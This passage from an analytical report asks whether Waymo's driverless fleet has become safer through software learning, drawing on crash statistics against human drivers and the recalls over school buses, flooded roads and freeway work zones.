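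The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07. Developers therefore have to measure the correlation for each simulator and each quantity they want to estimate. Luo and colleagues also caution that their method estimates averages and may miss safety-critical problems. A simulator could predict the average gap between cars accurately and still be wrong about the one drive in 100,000 where the gap closes. A correlation measured with the old policy also may not hold for an update that takes the car into new situations, such as swerves that the simulator renders poorly.

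A 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% report some form of validation or measurement, but only 61, about a quarter, use more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. According to the survey, making one part of a simulator more realistic doesn't establish that a car will pass or fail the same tests on the road as in simulation. Waymo says its automated Critic and "calibrated driving data" let it measure driving quality precisely in any scenario, but gives no figures to support this.

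### Approving an update on incomplete evidence

Whoever approves an update, whether a company's safety board or a government agency, has to accept some uncertainty. Kalra and Paddock expected this and recommended pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, governments and consumers sharing the liability. They also argued that regulators should plan from the start to revise their rules, using scheduled safety reviews and pilot results. Retraining strengthens their case, because a one-time approval would soon apply to a driving policy that cars no longer use.

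A pilot release can detect a bad mistake fairly quickly. Suppose a developer sends an update to 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, so the updated cars cover 200,000 miles a week. If the update made them crash ten times as often as human drivers, there would be nearly four crashes a week. Even with no crashes, it would take eight weeks to show that the crash rate is no higher than the human one. The same test would take about 20 weeks for injuries and 26 years for deaths.

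The approver can also ask how far each version drove, how many failures of each type it had, and how well the simulator predicted earlier results on the road. In the Shanghai test, the distances and failure counts would have been enough to reject the claim that the test demonstrated an improvement.

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars released early might improve sooner and save more lives overall, but that crashes by an unready system could turn the public against the whole industry. The argument for early release depends on the cars becoming safer as they gain experience on the road.

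## Have deployed fleets become safer by learning from failures?

Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Their crash rate may have fallen further in the first half of 2026, but the drop is small enough to be chance. Waymo also doesn't publish crash results by software version, which could link the drop to learning. The best-documented fix was for cars driving past stopped school buses, a fault that a software update had introduced. Federal regulators say most of the incidents they identified happened after the fix. Waymo first responded to two later faults by keeping its cars away from the dangerous roads.

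To credit learning for a fleet's improved safety, someone has to show that the retrained software crashes less than the old software on the same roads. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet has two in its first year and one in its second. The fleet is safer than human drivers in both years, but its crash rate could have halved because the company expanded into quiet suburbs, even if the driving policy did not improve.

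### Waymo and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety page compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

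Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

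This method comes from peer-reviewed research by Waymo staff. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles that sorted crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo's summary, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The figures at 271.3 million miles are very similar. The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, which are 48% less common than for human drivers and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so it is unclear how many of these a better policy could have prevented.

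Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The correction for unreported crashes may be inaccurate because it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Another objection is that the average human driver is easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that sober drivers' crash rate is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance claims show that newer cars explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles,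 in which injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers and 90% less frequent than for drivers of recent models.

Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, when there is nobody inside to be hurt. That can't explain the airbag results, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

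None of these objections seems large enough to account for a gap of around 80%. But the gap applies to Waymo's mixed system, not to driverless cars in general. In an early comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, then Waymo's main rival there, had a higher crash rate than Waymo.

### Has the crash rate fallen?

Waymo's safety page shows running totals since driverless service began, which make recent changes hard to see. Subtracting the totals as of December 2025, which appear in an earlier version of the page, gives the crashes in the following six months. The table shows the results for injury crashes in the four cities that both versions cover. The crash counts in brackets are calculated from the published rates and distances.

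| Injury crashes per million miles | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.77 (41) | 0.48 (14) |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 (34) | 0.82 (24) |
| Phoenix | 0.58 (40) | 0.51 (12) |
| Austin | 0.65 (7) | 0.39 (4) |
| All four | 0.71 (122) | 0.59 (54) |

The injury crash rate fell in every city. If each city had kept its earlier rate, there would have been about 69 injury crashes in those six months instead of 54. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. Crashes with an airbag deployment rose from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles, but that could easily be chance too.

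More than half of the improvement came from the San Francisco Bay Area. The human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison there also fell, from 7.47 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo may have updated its human data, or its cars may now drive more in places where people crash less. Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers in injury crashes hardly changed, going from 81.7% to 82.1%.

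Waymo's advantage in injury crashes has not changed much over a longer period either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles. Waymo has refined its comparison since then, so the two percentages don't match exactly. But most of the advantage was apparently in place before the driverless fleet had much experience to learn from. Waymo had already learned a great deal from simulation and test driving with people at the wheel.

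A steady advantage could also hide some learning. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo had expanded to 15 American cities by August 2026 and that its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. If the driving policy had stayed the same, Waymo's safety record might have got worse.

Crashes with serious injuries seem to show clearer progress, but the percentages depend on very few crashes. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* gives a reduction of 85% at 56.7 million miles, compared with 95% now. The published figures imply three such crashes by December 2025 and the same three by June 2026. At the earlier rate, another 100 million miles would have added about 1.8 crashes on average, with a 17% chance of adding none. The count may also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as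 "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided industry-wide reported incidents from 2020 to 2024 by the distance driven. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but the trend was not statistically significant. The calculation also used incidents from several states but miles only from California, so it is weak evidence about whether fleets became safer.

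Waymo says it combines all its software versions because dividing the miles would make the results less certain. This is a fair point about single releases. The August 2025 release was in use for about 11 weeks, during which the fleet drove at most about 30 million miles and would have had around 20 injury crashes. Comparing longer periods would be more informative. If two half-years had the same mileage and the first had 60 injury crashes, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a 45% fall in injury crashes, but would usually miss a 20% fall.

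### What Tesla's miles can show

Tesla's crash figures for supervised driving measure the software and the owner together, so a fall in crashes after an update is hard to interpret. The software may have improved, but owners may also have become more attentive or started using the system on easier roads.

Tesla's robotaxis could provide a cleaner test. If all 476 registered in Texas in September 2026 drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 1.4 million miles a month. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles on the Austin streets where its cars drive. At that rate, Tesla's fleet would have four or five injury crashes a month. If the fleet drove for about three weeks without one, the rule of three would imply that its injury-crash rate was below that estimate.

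Such a calculation requires the company to publish its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types among all companies that file federal crash reports, but that method can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

US federal investigations of Tesla also provide little evidence about failure rates. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. Earlier, in December 2023, Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars for an update meant to make sure that drivers using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, paid attention. Four months later, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it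 was adequate. The update concerned how the car supervises its driver, so it does not show whether a driving policy learns.

### An update that sent cars past school buses

The school-bus case shows one fault and its repair in more detail. In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles.

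On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted the intentions of other road users in a new way, and by mid-September it was in wide use. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would stop or slow for a school bus, but the software would then wrongly determine that the car was in the way. The car would drive on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo says the older features had not caused this behaviour before the release. The update was therefore a regression, in which a change to prediction disrupted a decision elsewhere in the system.

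On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off, and continued along the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), says that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably already happened.

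Waymo's own monitoring had also found an event on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on. In October the company's engineers examined a rise in such events and identified the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, updating the last car eight weeks after the first known event. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the fleet's total mileage at the end of September. That figure and the December total imply that the fleet drove roughly 25 million miles in those eight weeks.

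With the new software, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The update also included unspecified improvements around school buses. The recall report doesn't mention retraining, so engineers may have changed a rule, retrained a network or done both. It also doesn't say whether the Critic, Waymo's automated reviewer, flagged any of the events.

Austin's school district, meanwhile, counted five more violations after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November, according to a 20 November district memo quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused.

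Four days later, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo about the 19 incidents the district had documented by then, and whether it had a software fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

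Recall 25E084 covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. A company therefore could not have detected the regression in the August release from crash statistics alone.

### The incidents after the fix

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It sent a message asking a remote assistance worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its inquiry also covers similar incidents in Austin.

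The car had waited, as the November fix was meant to ensure, though its software was apparently unsure about the bus's signals. A human mistake then sent it forward. A repair aimed at the original fault couldn't have prevented this, and more training of the driving policy would help only if the car learned to recognise the signals without asking for help. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this when it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give a rate for comparison.

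By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News. EVMagz and Waymo's own pages give the miles that Waymo drove in Austin, which make a rough comparison possible:

| Period | Violations | School weeks | Miles in those weeks | Violations per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August to 20 November 2025 | 19 | 13 | 3.8 million | 5.0 |
| 20 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 5 | 1.9 million | 2.6 |

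The violation rate seems to have halved, but the mileage is an estimate and the second period leaves out about three weeks of holidays. Even if the rate had stayed the same, there was about a one-in-seven chance that five or fewer of the 24 violations would fall in the second period. The district may also have been watching more closely by then. The fix clearly didn't end the problem, and these figures suggest but don't prove that it helped.

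On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, about three quarters of Waymo's own vehicles according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). A recall query examines whether a repair was adequate, and it can lead to a new or wider recall. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair, according to a Reuters report published as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

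NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the fix is compatible with both an unchanged rate of violations and a fall of about 80%, because the period after the fix was much longer. The fleet drove about 28 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and roughly 190 million from then until the query opened, or about 150 million excluding the summer holidays. If the rate of violations had not changed, about 84% of the incidents should have come after the fix. If only slightly more than half did, the rate would have fallen by about 80%.

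The result also depends on when NHTSA stopped counting. If its list ended in January 2026, the fleet had driven no farther during school weeks after the fix than before it, so a majority of incidents after the fix would mean that the rate had not fallen. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Only about a fifth of the violations Austin had counted by mid-January came after 20 November, so many of NHTSA's later incidents must have happened in other cities or after mid-January.

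Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. If correct, the lack of citations would be meaningful evidence. About 21 school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the query, and Austin alone had counted about one violation per school week after the fix. At that rate, even if only one violation in three led to a citation, Waymo would have received about seven citations, and the chance of receiving none would be about one in 1,000.

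But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness catches it and someone decides to issue one. Bot Mutiny could not confirm Waymo's claim. If the cars did improve by the spring, the November fix can't fully explain it, because violations continued in January. In its reply, Waymo didn't say what changed afterwards. It could have retrained the policy, added a rule, or trained its remote workers to recognise a school bus's signals.

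### Keeping cars out of floods and work zones

Two recalls in 2026 began by restricting where the cars could drive. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Better detection alone would not have been enough, as with the policies that marked an obstacle correctly and still drove into it.

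The same day, Waymo changed its weather limits and maps to restrict service at times and places with a higher risk of such floods. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and all the driverless software in use since March 2022. Unlike the school-bus fault, this one had apparently existed for about four years, and driving more miles had not removed it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dated 11 May, describes the final remedy as still under development.

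The second recall involved closed freeway construction zones. In April and May, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The cars could enter a closed zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid the zones, as NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) explains.

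| Recall | Vehicles | First response | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 25E084 | 3,067 | Software update, complete eight weeks after the first known event | Installed by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, 26E026 | 3,791 | Weather limits and map changes on the same day | In development in May 2026 |
| Freeway work zones, 26E035 | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving | In development in June 2026 |

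Restricting the operating domain was sensible because it protects people immediately, while retraining and testing can take weeks. But it can also reduce incidents to zero without changing how the cars drive. A policy that would have driven into deep water on 19 April would still do so on 21 April if it encountered a flood.

A car that avoids flooded roads also makes no new recordings of them to learn from. When Waymo lifts a restriction, the first weeks without it will be a better test of the repair than the months of safe driving under it.

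Waymo's comparison with human drivers would say little about the work-zone repair in any case, because it covers surface streets and leaves out freeways.

### What else could have made the fleet safer

Lidar, radar and a computer that can't be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone probably explain much of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's cars have had these from the beginning, which is consistent with an advantage that was already about 80% at 7.1 million miles. They are less likely to explain improvement from one year to the next, unless the company replaces its hardware. Waymo now has both fifth- and sixth-generation systems on the road, so some later improvement could come from new equipment.

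A fleet can become safer through better maps, without any change in its driving policy. If a car meets a closed ramp and the company marks the ramp on its map, the whole fleet can avoid it the next day. The fleet has learned from a failure, in a sense, but only about that ramp. A policy that had learned to recognise closures could also handle unmapped ones. Crash statistics alone can't show which of these improvements made a fleet safer.

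A fleet's crash rate depends on its operating domain. Opening service in a quiet suburb lowers the rate, and expanding to a new city with unfamiliar road layouts may raise it. Waymo's adjustment for location partly corrects for this, but it uses human crash rates, and the places that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for a driving policy. A flooded road might raise the human crash rate only slightly but cause every car running the same software to fail.

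The statistics also partly reflect the work of remote helpers, because Waymo's cars can request help from a person in uncommon situations. Hiring more helpers or training them better could reduce incidents without any change to the driving policy. Remote help can also cause a violation, as the January incident shows. Waymo's safety page describes the program but doesn't give the number of requests per mile. If that number fell while the crash rate held steady, it would be good evidence that the software was handling more by itself.

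The cleanest way to isolate an update's effect is to install it in a random half of a city's cars and compare the two halves over the same weeks, so that both have the same maps, weather, traffic and remote workers. Crashes are too rare for a short comparison, but violations around school buses were common enough that a large effect could have appeared within a few months. Leaving a known fault in half the fleet that long would be hard to justify, so the method suits routine updates better than urgent repairs.

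Waymo carried out a brief version of this in November 2025, when it installed the school-bus fix in stages over 12 days. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, the company has information about the software on each vehicle. It could therefore identify the software version involved in each of the five violations that Austin's school district counted between 5 and 20 November. If all five cars had the old software, that would be modest evidence that the fix worked, but if several had the new software, the company had reason to doubt the fix before it announced the recall.
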